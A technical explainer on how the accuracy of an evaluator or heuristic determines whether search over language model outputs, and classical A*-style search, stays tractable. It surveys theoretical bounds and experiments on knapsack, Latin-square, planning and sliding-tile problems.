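# How accurate an evaluator must be for guided search over language model outputs to be tractable

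## Search over model outputs and the two ways an evaluator can fail it

A language model produces text one step at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next step. A program randomly draws a step according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the output is complete. Ordinary use produces one output this way. Search over model outputs, also called inference-time or test-time search, uses more computation without changing the model. A program generates many partial or complete outputs, scores them, and uses the scores to choose which to extend, drop or return.

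The base model proposes the steps, and an evaluator does the scoring. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a neural network trained to grade lines of reasoning, or a second language model instructed to judge. A process evaluator is one that can score an unfinished output. Most evaluators make mistakes, and a search may call an evaluator thousands of times on a single problem, so the success of the search depends on how many mistakes it can tolerate, and of what kind.

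### The tree of outputs

The possible outputs for one prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, every partial output (a prefix) is a node, each possible next step is a branch, and the complete outputs are the leaves. A step can be a single token (a word or a fragment of one) or something larger, such as a sentence or a line of a proof. Zhu and Lu (2026) note in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that a program can get the exact probability of a token, but for a whole sentence it can usually only draw samples. Smaller steps also allow finer guidance but create more branching, according to Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*.

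The horizon T is the number of steps in a complete output. If every prefix has b possible next steps, the search tree has b^T leaves. Sampling only a few candidates at each step still leads to exponential growth. *A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) samples k continuations of each prefix, and without a cap the number of prefixes at depth d grows as k^d. Four candidates per step over twenty steps produce about 1.1 trillion outputs, and doubling the horizon squares that number. A search is tractable if the computation it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in T.

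Nobody enumerates such a tree, because the base model's probabilities already favour some branches. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of three, a few attempts are enough. Search is hard when the chance of a good output shrinks exponentially with the horizon. The program then needs a way to tell promising prefixes from hopeless ones early. Without such information, any algorithm generally needs on the order of b^d steps to find a solution at depth d, according to *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (Dinh et al., 2012).

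### Four ways to use the scores

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest method, draws N complete outputs independently, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The evaluator only has to score complete outputs, and no attempt uses information from earlier ones. Rejection sampling is similar, but it keeps drawing complete outputs until a test accepts one.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes. At each step it extends each one in several ways, scores the results, keeps the best few and permanently discards the rest. The computation it needs is therefore linear in T regardless of the evaluator's quality, and a bad evaluator makes it lose solutions rather than run longer. Particle methods are similar but randomised. They copy prefixes with probabilities proportional to their scores, so a low-scoring prefix can still survive.

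Best-first tree search keeps every unexpanded prefix in a queue and always extends the one with the best priority. In A*, the classical version, the priority is f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is the evaluator's estimate of the remaining cost. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses Levin tree search, a variant that needs no evaluator. It first extends the prefix with the lowest ratio of depth to the base model's probability of reaching it. This ordering is only as informative as the probabilities. For a binary tree with one solution at depth d and probability 1/2 on every branch, *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) derives a bound of (d + 1)·2^(d+1) expansions from the probabilities alone.

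Search with backtracking extends one prefix at a time and erases recent steps when the score turns bad. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that removes a fixed number of tokens whenever the evaluator rejects the prefix, up to a set quota. Other versions backtrack at random, moving up or down the tree with probabilities that depend on the scores.

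### The true value and the distance to the goal

The ideal process evaluator for a given base model returns the true value V* of each prefix, which is the expected final score if the base model completes that prefix by ordinary sampling. If a complete output scores 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is not, V* is the probability that the completed output is correct. The definition also works for graded scores.

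*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) uses a toy case in which each step is a, b or c with equal probability, and an output is valid if it contains no c. V* is the probability that a randomly completed prefix will be valid. If the prefix contains no c and has k steps left, V* = (2/3)^k, which is about 0.088 when k = 6. If the prefix already contains a c, V* = 0.

Under V*, the value of a prefix is the average of the values of its possible next prefixes, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A program with access to V* would hardly need to search, because it could sample each next step in proportion to its base-model probability times the value of the resulting prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this exactly reproduces the base model's distribution over correct outputs. Computing V* is usually intractable, so developers approximate it, often by training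 a network on the outcomes of sampled completions.

Heuristic search, a field that developed around puzzles and route-finding long before language models, has a different ideal, called h*. Every step has a cost, and h* of a node is the cost of the lowest-cost path from that node to a solution, or infinity if no solution lies below it. The evaluator, which this field calls a heuristic, estimates h*. *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions* (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard heuristic for sliding-tile puzzles, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. Since a move shifts one tile by one square, the sum never exceeds the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle.

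The quantity −log V* behaves like h*. It is 0 at a correct complete output, grows as success becomes less probable, and is infinite at a dead end. Suppose only one correct completion remains and the base model takes its steps with probabilities p₁ to p_k. Then V* is the product of those probabilities and −log V* is the sum of the terms −log p, so −log V* equals h* on a tree where a step of probability p has length −log p. If several correct completions remain, V* is the sum of their probabilities, and −log V* is less than the length of the shortest single path.

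Control theory gives the same quantity a more exact interpretation. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) considers a controller that can change the natural random motion of a system but is penalized for each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If v is the smallest total penalty still to come, exp(−v) obeys the same averaging recursion as V*. So −log V* is a cost-to-go, the minimum penalty for steering the base model from this prefix to a correct ending. It measures improbability rather than length, so a thousand steps that the base model always gets right add nothing to it.

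Scores in working systems do not always estimate a distance. Chatziveroglou sets h to 1 minus a reward between 0 and 1, and explicitly does not treat h as a distance estimate. A theorem about errors in h* does not transfer directly to such a score, even when the search procedure is called A*.

### What a perfect evaluator buys

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) analyses a case where a correct output takes n steps, the base model gets each step right with probability 1/2, and a single wrong step leads to a dead end. A full attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^n, so a program that only makes independent full attempts needs about 2^n of them on average, and the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most k/2^n.

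If an evaluator detects a dead end at once, the program can return to the last good step and draw again. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole path takes 2n. For n = 20, that is 40 draws, against roughly a million full attempts. The gap is wider in calls to the base model, because a blind attempt runs to its full length before anything tests it. Botta and colleagues work out a matching case, in which the base model flips fair coins and the only correct output is a string of T zeros. Full attempts take T·2^T calls on average, while step-by-step generation with a perfect process evaluator takes 2T. For T = 20, that is about 21 million calls against 40.

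On this path, −log₂ V* equals the number of steps remaining. Coverage is how many times more probable an output or step is under the target distribution than under the base model. Here the correct output has coverage 2^n, and each correct step has coverage 2. Sampling whole outputs therefore takes computation proportional to 2^n, while sampling step by step takes computation proportional to 2n.

The example makes the evaluator's task easy in one respect. The evaluator only has to recognise dead ends, which is a yes-or-no judgement that does not require the numerical value of V*, and it recognises them at the step where the mistake occurs. Some real mistakes can be detected only many steps later.

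### Wasted computation and wrong answers

An imperfect evaluator can underrate a good prefix, so that the program explores the right branch too little or abandons it. It can also overrate a dead end, so that the program keeps extending it. The harm this does depends on what happens at the leaves.

If the program has an exact final check, a test of complete outputs that never errs, it never returns a wrong answer. A proof checker applied to a correctly stated theorem is such a check. If the evaluator overrates a dead end, the search may extend it to a complete output, but the check rejects that output and the search continues. If the evaluator underrates a prefix, the solution takes longer to find, and a procedure that discards prefixes for good, as beam search does, may never find it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a version of this for sampling. With exact final scores, the output of their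 backtracking walk converges to the correct distribution even if the evaluator's error on prefixes stays fixed, and a larger error only lengthens the walk. They also note that such convergence is impossible without exact final scores.

Without an exact final check, the program returns whichever output the evaluator scores highest, even if it is wrong. In full attempts at the path of 20 steps, about one output in 1,050,000 is correct. Suppose the evaluator gives full marks to every correct output and, by mistake, to one wrong output in a thousand. Among outputs with full marks, wrong ones then outnumber correct ones by about 1,050 to 1. With the check, the program rejects about a thousand wrong candidates before it finds a correct one, which is little work compared with generating a million attempts. Without it, a program that picks among the outputs with full marks is wrong more than 99.9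 per cent of the time, and drawing more samples does not help because the ratio of wrong to correct candidates stays the same. Selecting outputs because the evaluator overrates them, not because they are good, is called exploitation.

Wei and colleagues observe that tree search does best where final verification is reliable, mainly in mathematics and program synthesis. Reported gains there are often 10 to 40 per cent over always taking the most probable next step. This pattern fits the argument, but the evidence comes from many separate systems, not from an experiment that varied only the verification.

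### Four measures of error

Proofs about search define "accurate" differently. Classical work measures errors in distance, while work on language models mostly measures errors in value. In the table, h and V are the evaluator's estimates of h* and V*.

| Measure | Definition | Numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| Additive error | h differs from h* by at most a fixed amount, however far the goal | With a bound of 2, a true distance of 20 can score 18 to 22, and a true distance of 200 can score 198 to 202 |
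| Relative error | h differs from h* by at most a fixed fraction of h* | With a bound of 10 per cent, 20 can score 18 to 22, and 200 can score 180 to 220 |
| Log-error | The absolute difference between log V and log V* | V* = 0.10 and V = 0.12 give ln 1.2, about 0.18; so do 0.0010 and 0.0012 |
| Bellman error | The mismatch between a prefix's score and the average score of its next prefixes | A prefix scores 0.50; its two equally probable successors score 0.66 and 0.44, average 0.55; the ratio is 1.10 and the error 0.10 |

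Dinh and colleagues let the relative error differ on the two sides, so that (1 − ε₁)h* ≤ h ≤ (1 + ε₂)h*. Replacing an additive error bound with a relative one seems to matter little near the goal but allows much larger errors far from it, and the classical accuracy thresholds depend on which bound is used.

Because −log V* is a distance, a bound on log-error is a bound on additive error in that distance. Rohatgi and colleagues require V/V* to lie between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, which limits the log-error to log(1 + ε). A relative bound on −log V* is much looser, because the error it allows grows with the distance. In base 2, a 10 per cent error in a distance of 20 makes V wrong by a factor of 4, while the same relative error in a distance of 200 makes it wrong by a factor of about a million. At a dead end V* is 0, so any positive score there has infinite log-error. A finite bound on log-error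 therefore requires an evaluator that scores every dead end exactly 0, which no network with strictly positive outputs can do.

Zhu and Lu define Bellman error as a ratio, as in the table, and require that the ratio stay below 1 + ε in both directions at every prefix. This error can be estimated without knowing V*, because it compares the evaluator's score at one step with its score at the next. But the comparison means little unless the scores at the leaves are tied to the true values. For example, an evaluator that gives 0.5 to every prefix is consistent until the last step, where all of its error appears.

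If V is exact at the leaves and has a Bellman error of at most ε per step, its error k steps from the end is at most a factor of (1 + ε)^k. Over 100 steps, this bound is 2.7 for ε = 0.01 and almost 14,000 for ε = 0.1. Conversely, an evaluator whose scores are all within a factor of 1.2 of V* can still have a mismatch of up to a factor of 1.44 between consecutive steps.

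## Proofs for classical search: a tree with one solution

The first proofs about how accurate an evaluator must be concern A*, the best-first search that always extends the node with the smallest f = g + h. They date from 1969 to 1983 and settle the simple case of a tree with a single solution. If the error in h stays constant as the distance to the goal grows, search time is linear in T. If the error grows as the logarithm of the distance, search time is polynomial. If the error is proportional to the distance, search time is exponential, and a smaller proportion slows the growth but leaves it exponential.

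### How A* decides what to expand

A* starts with only the root in its queue. It expands a node by replacing it in the queue with all its children, and it stops when the next node in the queue is the goal. *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph* (Pohl, 1970) measures the work of a search by the number of nodes expanded, because the main loop runs once per expansion on any machine.

If h is 0 everywhere, then f = g and A* searches the tree level by level. For a binary tree with the goal at depth T, *Some Results on a Formal Theory of Heuristic Search* (Pohl, 1969) calculates an average of 2^T + 2^(T−1) − 1/2 expansions, which is about 1.6 million for T = 20. If h = h*, A* goes straight to the goal and expands 21 nodes.

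For evaluators between these extremes, the number of nodes A* expands depends on how the f values of the wrong nodes compare with those on the solution path. Until the search ends, the queue holds exactly one node of the solution path, and A* cannot advance along the path while another node in the queue has a smaller f. Let M be the largest f on the solution path. A* never expands a node with f above M, and it must expand every node for which f is below M at the node and at all its ancestors. *On the Value of Good Advice* (Dinh, Russell and Su, 2007) gives both conditions in a more general form. Whether A* expands a node with f exactly equal to M depends on how the program breaks ties, and worst-case proofs assume that ties go to the wrong nodes.

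A bound on A* also has implications for other search algorithms. In *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, Dechter and Pearl study the sense in which A* is optimal, namely that it never expands a node that another algorithm could skip.

### One goal, and distances that run both ways

In the model that Pohl, Gaschnig and Pearl all use, every node has b children, every edge has length 1, and there is exactly one goal, at depth T. The search always recognises the goal on reaching it, which amounts to an exact final check, so evaluator errors affect only how long the search takes.

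Pohl lets steps run in both directions, so h*, the distance from a wrong node to the goal, is the number of steps back up to the solution path plus the number of steps down it to the goal. Erasing a step, in effect, counts the same as writing one. Dinh and colleagues count only downward paths. With a single goal, that would make the problem trivial, because any evaluator with a bounded error would have to give every wrong node an infinite score, and A* would never leave the solution path. Under Pohl's definition a wrong node has a finite h*, and the evaluator can make it look attractive.

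If a wrong branch leaves the solution path at distance j from the goal, a node d steps into the branch has path length g = T − j + d and true remaining distance h* = j + d. Its true f is g + h* = T + 2d, so each wrong step adds 2, one for taking the step and one for undoing it. On the solution path, the true f stays at T. A* follows a wrong branch for as long as the error in h offsets this difference.

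### How far A* follows a wrong branch

In the worst case, h is exact on the solution path and as low as the error bound allows everywhere else, so M = T.

With an additive error of k, a wrong node can have f = T + 2d − k. This is at most T when d ≤ k/2, so A* follows each wrong branch to depth k/2, rounded down. Down to that depth, the wrong branches at one path node contain b^(k/2) − 1 nodes, or b^(k/2) with the path node itself. There are T path nodes above the goal, so the total including the goal is T·b^(k/2) + 1. For any fixed b and k, this bound is linear in T.

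With a relative error of ε, h can be as low as (1 − ε)(j + d), which gives f = T + 2d − ε(j + d). A* then follows the branch as long as d ≤ εj/(2 − ε). This limit grows in proportion to j, so A* searches deepest in the branches that leave near the root. In the branch at the root alone, A* can expand on the order of b^(εT/(2−ε)) nodes, which is exponential in T for any fixed ε above 0.

If the additive error grows as k = c·log_b T, the factor b^(k/2) equals T^(c/2), and the total is about T^(1+c/2). This is polynomial in T, but the degree rises with c, from 2 at c = 2 to 6 at c = 10.

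The table gives the worst-case number of expansions for b = 2, with branch depths rounded down to whole steps.

| Largest underestimate off the path | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 1,001 |
| 2 steps | 201 | 2,001 |
| 20 steps | 102,401 | 1,024,001 |
| 2·log₂ T steps (13.3 and 19.9) | 6,401 | 512,001 |
| 10 per cent of the distance | 781 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| 20 per cent of the distance | 22,519 | 2.9 × 10^34 |
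| 100 per cent (h = 0) | 2.5 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^301 |

At T = 100, an error of 20 per cent requires less search than a fixed error of 20 steps, because 20 per cent of the remaining distance shrinks as the search approaches the goal. At T = 1,000, the fixed error requires ten times as much search as at T = 100, while the relative error makes the search intractable. An evaluator that does better in a test on short problems could therefore easily do worse on long ones.

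With a 20 per cent error, ε/(2 − ε) is 1/9, so A* goes one level deeper into a wrong branch for every nine steps between that branch and the solution. The number of expansions therefore doubles with every nine steps added to T, and passes a million at T = 150. At T = 100, the 20 path nodes closest to the root, with their wrong branches, account for four-fifths of all expansions.

Halving the relative error roughly halves the exponent, which reduces the search by a factor of about 10^17 at T = 1,000, but the search still grows exponentially with T. To keep the deepest wrong branch to log₂ T levels, the relative error would have to be at most about 12 per cent at T = 100 and 2 per cent at T = 1,000. In general, the error must shrink in proportion to (log T)/T.

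The effect of an additive error also depends on the branching factor, b. An error of 4 multiplies the size of the search by 4 in a binary tree, but by 10,000 if every node has 100 children. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, point out that if b grows polynomially with the size of the problem, the size of the search is still polynomial for a constant error, but the degree of the polynomial rises with the error.

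### Who proved what

Pohl's theorem allows h to be up to ε steps too high or too low. In the worst case, h is ε too high on the solution path and ε too low everywhere else. The errors on right and wrong nodes then differ by 2ε, and the search expands at most 2^ε·T + 1 nodes of the binary tree.

Pohl also bounded the number of expansions when nodes are ranked by h alone, without g, the distance already travelled. For an error ε of at least 1, the bound becomes 2^(2ε−1)·T + 1. A wrong step now raises the score by 1 instead of 2, so the same error can lead the search about twice as deep into a wrong branch. With an error of 5 and T = 100, the bound is 51,201 expansions, compared with 3,201 for g + h.

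Most of the analysis of proportional error comes from Gaschnig (1977). *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?* derives a worst-case formula relating the amount of search to relative error on uniform trees. Helmert and Röger also credit Gaschnig with extending Pohl's tractable case from constant to logarithmic error. They stress that these results require a single goal and a search space in which no two paths lead to the same state, conditions that planning problems commonly violate.

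### Errors that fall at random

In these calculations, every error falls where it does the most harm. Pohl conceded that such cases can occur but are unlikely in practice, and the next step was to treat the errors as random.

*Probabilistic Analysis of the Complexity of A\** (Huyn, Dechter and Pearl, 1980) analyses A\* on the same tree when h at each node is a random number between 0 and h\*, so h never overestimates. The distribution of h can depend on the node's distance from the goal but not on the values of h at neighbouring nodes. *Heuristic Search Theory* (Pearl, 1981) surveys the results.

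If the relative error at every node exceeds some fixed ε with a probability p greater than 1/b, the mean number of expansions is exponential in T. A wrong node has b children, of which on average bp are also underrated by more than ε. When p is greater than 1/b, bp is above 1, so the number of underrated nodes grows by that factor at each level, and A* follows them down to the depth εj/(2 − ε) found above. A large branching factor is therefore a handicap here too. In a binary tree, the theorem applies once more than half the nodes have large errors, but with 100 children per node, slightly more than one in a hundred is enough.

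Random errors create much less work for the search than adversarial ones. With b = 2, ε = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the wrong branch at the root for T = 1,000 has on average about 300 million underrated nodes at its deepest level, compared with about 10^33 when an adversary chooses the errors. But the number still grows exponentially with T, so proportional accuracy does not make the search tractable even when errors are random.

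Pearl then analysed the range between constant and proportional error, with the full treatment in *Knowledge Versus Search* (*Artificial Intelligence, Volume 20*, 1983). If the typical error grows as some function φ of the distance, the mean cost grows approximately as G(T)·exp(cφ(T)), where c is a positive constant and G(T) grows no faster than T². The typical error is in the exponent, as k is in the worst-case formula. If φ(T) = a·ln T, the exponential factor is T^(ca) and the cost is at most of order T^(2+ca). If φ grows faster than every multiple of ln T, the cost grows faster than every polynomial. Pearl concludes that logarithmic precision is necessary and sufficient for a polynomial mean cost.

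The error has to be logarithmic, not merely polylogarithmic. If it grows as (log T)^k with k above 1, the amount of search grows as exp(c(log T)^k), which is faster than any polynomial in T. With natural logarithms and c = 1, the exponential factor at T = 1,000 is 1,000 for φ = ln T and about 5 × 10^20 for φ = (ln T)².

### What independence hides

Assuming that errors at neighbouring nodes are independent may make the average case look better than it is. Under that assumption, A* gets deep into a wrong branch only if the evaluator makes a new underestimate at every level. But if whatever misled the evaluator at the top of the branch also misleads it further down, one error is enough to make A* search the whole branch.

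With b = 2 and p = 0.4, bp is 0.8, so the theorem of Huyn and colleagues does not apply. If errors are independent, the expected number of nodes that A* can reach through large underestimates alone, ten levels below the top of a wrong branch, is 0.4 × 0.8^10, or about 0.04. If all nodes in the branch share the same error, it is 0.4 × 2^10, or about 410. The proportion of underrated nodes is the same in both cases. With shared errors, the expected number doubles at each level for any p above 0, so the threshold at 1/b disappears.

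*Analysis of Heuristic Search Models* (Sudkamp and Shanahan, 1987) simulated A* with independent errors and then compared a simulation with a real puzzle. In a binary tree with one solution and errors spread evenly between −5 and +5, A* expanded an average of about 344 nodes at T = 100 and 700 at T = 200 over 35 runs. Pohl's worst-case figures are 3,201 and 6,401. Both the average and the worst case grew linearly with T, but the average grew about a ninth as fast.

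Sudkamp and Shanahan measured the distribution of heuristic values on sample 15-puzzles, using the standard heuristic for sliding tiles, and drew independent values from it in the simulation. For solutions of 20 moves, the search averaged 40 expansions in the simulation and 189 in the puzzle. For 30 moves, it averaged 696 and 3,870. Both series grow exponentially, but this growth begins at longer solutions in the simulation. The simulated tree differs from the puzzle in its simpler structure as well as its independent values. Sudkamp and Shanahan picked independence as an assumption to relax next, because one move in the real puzzle changes the heuristic by at most 1, so a badly underrated position has badly underrated neighbours.

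### Spread matters more than bias

An evaluator h can guide A* perfectly without being close to h* in absolute terms. If h is 1,000 steps too high at every node, including the goal, it adds the same constant to every f and leaves the order of the queue unchanged.

Suppose h is exactly 0.8 times h* at every node. It then ranks all nodes correctly by distance, but A* can still need 22,519 expansions at T = 100 and 2.9 × 10^34 at T = 1,000, the same as in the table. The values of h are too small relative to g, so A* keeps returning to shallow nodes, where g + h is lower. Multiplying h by 1.25 makes it exact and reduces the number of expansions to 101 and 1,001. Multiplying h by a constant does not help if h is exact on the solution path and 20 per cent too low elsewhere, because the error then distorts the ranking of nodes.

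Zahavi and colleagues describe a 1991 model by Chenoweth and Davis that generalises this point. It predicts a polynomial amount of search whenever the values of h cluster within a logarithmic margin of h* plus some non-negative function that never decreases as the distance to the goal grows. This function can be large, so the evaluator can overestimate heavily if it does so consistently. If h grows more slowly than the distance to the goal, the amount of search becomes exponential, but multiplying h by a constant can often fix this. The requirement of logarithmic accuracy therefore applies to the scatter of h around a suitable curve, which need not be h*.

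### Why simple backtracking gains less from accuracy

Pearl also compares A* with simple backtracking, a depth-first procedure that follows one path to the depth limit and steps back only when no options remain below. Backtracking stores a single path, so its memory use is linear in T, while A* stores every node it has expanded. But backtracking takes exponential time and makes poor use of the heuristic. A more accurate h helps A* more than it helps backtracking.

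This is because backtracking, if it picks the wrong child at the root, has to search everything below that child before it tries another. In a binary tree with T = 100, that is about 10^30 nodes. Even if the evaluator picks the right child 99 times in 100, the first choice alone adds about 10^28 nodes to the expected number searched. A* searches far fewer nodes after the same mistake, because f rises as it goes further down the wrong branch, and it leaves the branch once another node has a lower f. Backtracking procedures for language models that erase recent steps when a score turns bad can also leave a branch early, so Pearl's conclusion about simple backtracking does not apply to them.

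Pearl called for work on mixed strategies that would combine the small memory of backtracking with the speed of A*. IDA*, which Zahavi and colleagues analyse, is such a strategy. It runs repeated depth-first searches that turn back wherever f exceeds a threshold, and it raises the threshold after each failed search. On a tree with whole-number scores that never overestimate, it needs at most T + 1 rounds, and no round expands more nodes than A* does in the worst case. Repetition therefore multiplies the worst-case number of node expansions by at most T + 1, so a polynomial bound remains polynomial.

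## Proofs for classical search: many solutions, repeated states and other search rules

The thresholds for the single-solution tree assume one goal and one path to it. Language model outputs rarely meet these assumptions, because most questions have several acceptable answers and a writer can order or word each answer in many ways. Extra solutions can make search much harder for A*, because it does not return a solution while any node in its queue has a lower f.

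### A bound that counts near-optimal solutions

Dinh and colleagues dropped the single-goal assumption in 2007 and extended the result in 2012. In their setting, any set of nodes in a b-ary tree can be solutions, and the nearest lies at depth T. If the evaluator underestimates h* by at most a fraction ε₁ and overestimates it by at most a fraction ε₂, A* expands at most 2b^(δT) + T·N_δ nodes, where δ = ε₁ + ε₂ and N_δ is the number of solutions at depth less than (1 + δ)T.

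In the worst case, A* searches the whole tree down to depth δT, which the first term counts. Below that depth, it follows only the paths to the N_δ near-optimal solutions, which the second term counts. Even the largest permitted underestimate cannot make A* expand a node deeper than δT if that node leads to no solution shallower than (1 + δ)T. With b = 2 and δ = 0.2, the first term is about 2.1 million at T = 100 and 3 × 10^60 at T = 1,000. Accuracy lowers the effective branching factor from b to b^δ, but the search still grows exponentially with T.

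Underestimates only slow A* down, while overestimates can also make it return a solution up to 1 + ε₂ times as long as the best one. The exponent in the 2007 paper is therefore 2εT for an evaluator that errs by up to ε in either direction and εT for one that never overestimates.

These bounds are nearly tight even when the solutions are placed at random. If each node is independently a solution with probability b^(−T), then with high probability some evaluator within the error limits makes A* expand at least b^(δT − 4√T)/8 nodes. This evaluator overestimates the distance at nodes close to a solution and underestimates it elsewhere, so its errors are not random.

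If near-optimal solutions are very common, a more accurate heuristic hardly helps. Take a tree in which every node at depth T is a solution, and let h = (1 − ε)h* everywhere. A node at depth g has f = (1 − ε)T + εg, which rises with g, so A* expands the tree level by level. With b = 2 and T = 20, it expands over a million nodes for every ε above 0, even though any path of 20 steps ends in a solution. Dinh and colleagues prove a more general version, in which A* expands at least b^(T−1) nodes however small the error.

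### Experiments with knapsacks and Latin squares

The 2012 paper tests the formula on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most profitable set of items that fits a weight limit. The search starts with all the items and removes one at a time, and the cost of each removal is that item's profit. An approximation algorithm supplies an h with a guaranteed δ. If the formula describes real searches, the logarithm of the number of expansions should rise linearly with δ. In 37 of 40 problems, a straight line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation.

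The benefit varied greatly. In one problem with 23 items, where profit was weight plus a fixed amount, A* with δ = 0.5 expanded 5,627 nodes, while a blind level-by-level search expanded 7.3 million. In a problem with 20 items whose profits equalled their weights, the figures were 731,425 and 900,630. In the second kind of problem, many sets of items probably come close to the optimum, and the formula predicts little gain when that happens.

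The evaluator took time to run, so expanding fewer nodes did not always make the search faster. In another of the 23-item problems, A* expanded 64 times fewer nodes than the blind search but took 218 seconds, compared with 140 for the blind search.

For a more controlled test, Dinh and colleagues used partly filled Latin squares, grids in which every number must appear once in each row and column. Each grid had only one completion, which they knew, so they could set h to exactly (1 − δ)h*. On a 20-by-20 grid with 176 empty cells, according to the fitted line, each additional percentage point of error multiplied the number of expansions by about 180.

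Korf, Reid and Edelkamp had earlier concluded that a heuristic shortens the effective depth of a search and leaves its branching factor unchanged. Dinh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that work's assumption that heuristic values have the same distribution at every depth as they do far down the tree. An accurate evaluator violates this assumption because nodes near the root are far from any solution, so it cannot give them low values.

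### Almost perfect evaluators in planning

In planning problems, different sequences of actions often lead to the same state. If a program treats every sequence as a separate node, N_δ counts all the paths to a solution as separate solutions. Merging repeated states removes the duplicates, but Helmert and Röger show that A* can still need exponentially many expansions when its evaluator is off by a small constant.

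They set h to h* − c, or to 0 where that would be negative, and count the states that A* must expand under any tie-breaking rule. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps and there are 10,092,544 reachable states. If c = 1, A* must expand 5,046,269 of them. If c = 3, it must expand all but 34.

The robot can carry the balls in almost any order, so about half of all states lie on some plan of 47 steps. At each of these states g + h* = 47, and an error of 1 lowers f to 46. A* must expand every node with f below 47 to rule out a shorter plan. All but a few of the remaining states lie on plans of 49 steps, and an error of 3 also lowers their f to 46.

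Two other domains behave similarly. In a family of elevator problems with n passengers, an error of 4 is enough to make A* expand nearly all the states, and the number of states grows faster than 3^n. When a robot has to move the top block of a tower to the bottom, A* with an error of 1 needs 3,749 expansions for 10 blocks and 2.6 million for 14.

Dinh and Dinh (2013), in *Inconsistency and Accuracy of Heuristics with A\* Search*, set these results aside as applying only to specific planning domains. This seems too hasty, because Helmert and Röger chose domains in which good plans are comparatively easy to find, and they say that similar theorems hold for most other benchmarks of this kind. However, some of the theorems concern specially built families of problems. Helmert and Röger's measurements on standard benchmarks are also mixed, with clear exponential growth in the Gripper and elevator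 domains but less conclusive results for blocks and logistics.

### Stopping at any acceptable answer

The hard part of Gripper is proving that a plan is the shortest. Planners that accept any valid plan solve all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, according to Helmert and Röger, while two leading optimal planners solved no more than 8 within reasonable limits. A search that ranks states by h* − c and ignores g goes straight towards the goal and loses guidance only when it is c steps away.

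Search over language model outputs usually stops at the first acceptable answer, such as a proof that the checker accepts or code that passes the tests. The Gripper result does not apply to this kind of search, which does not have to rule out shorter answers. It applies when the search must return the shortest proof or the most probable correct output. It can also apply when a search uses g + h as its priority without needing an optimal answer, because A* does the same work either way.

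Interchangeable wordings would then correspond to the balls in Gripper. A proof with ten independent lemmas has about 3.6 million orderings, all of nearly equal length. Helmert and Röger note that a planner that detects that the balls are interchangeable can solve Gripper in polynomial time. The equivalent for text would be to merge prefixes that mean the same thing, which requires a reliable way to tell when they do.

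### Greedy search depends on the order of nodes

Greedy best-first search always expands the node with the lowest h. A program that always extends the prefix with the highest reward-model score is doing greedy best-first search. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged. For example, with an evaluator equal to 0.8h*, greedy search goes straight to the goal in the single-goal tree, while A* searches exponentially many nodes.

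Guaranteeing the right order, however, requires small errors. At distance j from the goal, the right child is j − 1 steps away and a wrong child is j + 1 steps away. Their order cannot be reversed if the error on each is less than one step, or if the relative error is below 1/j. At T = 1,000, this guarantee requires a relative error below about 0.1 per cent near the root. Larger errors are harmless only if they preserve the order.

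Greedy search also ignores g, which rises along a wrong branch and eventually makes A* switch to another branch. *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* (Wilt and Ruml, 2011) describes a branch in which h starts too low and never changes. Greedy search must exhaust this branch, which can be arbitrarily large, before it returns to the right path. An evaluator that keeps giving high scores to fluent text after a wrong step would have the same effect.

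Weighted A* ranks nodes by g + w·h, with w above 1, so it relies more on the evaluator than A* does but still penalizes depth.

### Steps of unequal cost

All of these rules become more sensitive to evaluator error when some steps cost much more than others. Wilt and Ruml consider evaluators whose value changes by at most the cost of the step taken. If such an evaluator underestimates the remaining cost from a node by e, and b steps of cost s are available everywhere below that node, A* expands at least b^(e/2s) unnecessary nodes, unless dead ends or repeated states cut the branch short. Misjudging a single expensive step can create the whole error, but each cheap step raises f by at most 2s, so A* needs many cheap steps to make up for it. For b = 2 and e = 20, the number of unnecessary nodes is 1,024 with steps of cost 1 and about 10^30 with steps of cost 0.1.

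Wilt and Ruml illustrate this with a sliding-tile puzzle in which tiles 14 and 15 must swap places. They change only the cost of a move, adjusting the heuristic to match.

| Cost of moving a tile | A* expansions | Weighted A*, w = 3 | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every tile | 76,599 | 19,800 | 881 |
| The tile's number | 482,948 | 94,301 | 36,932 |
| The number squared | 3,575,939, without finishing | 1,699,265 | 1,156,044 |

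Their remedy is to estimate the number of remaining steps and ignore their cost. When the cost of a move was the cube of the tile's number, greedy search and weighted A* failed on some of 100 puzzles, while a search guided by the estimated number of steps solved them all in 0.01 seconds on average. Its solutions cost over eight times as much as the best found by any tested method. On grid maps, where neighbouring steps cost about the same and repeated states are common, estimating steps had no clear benefit.

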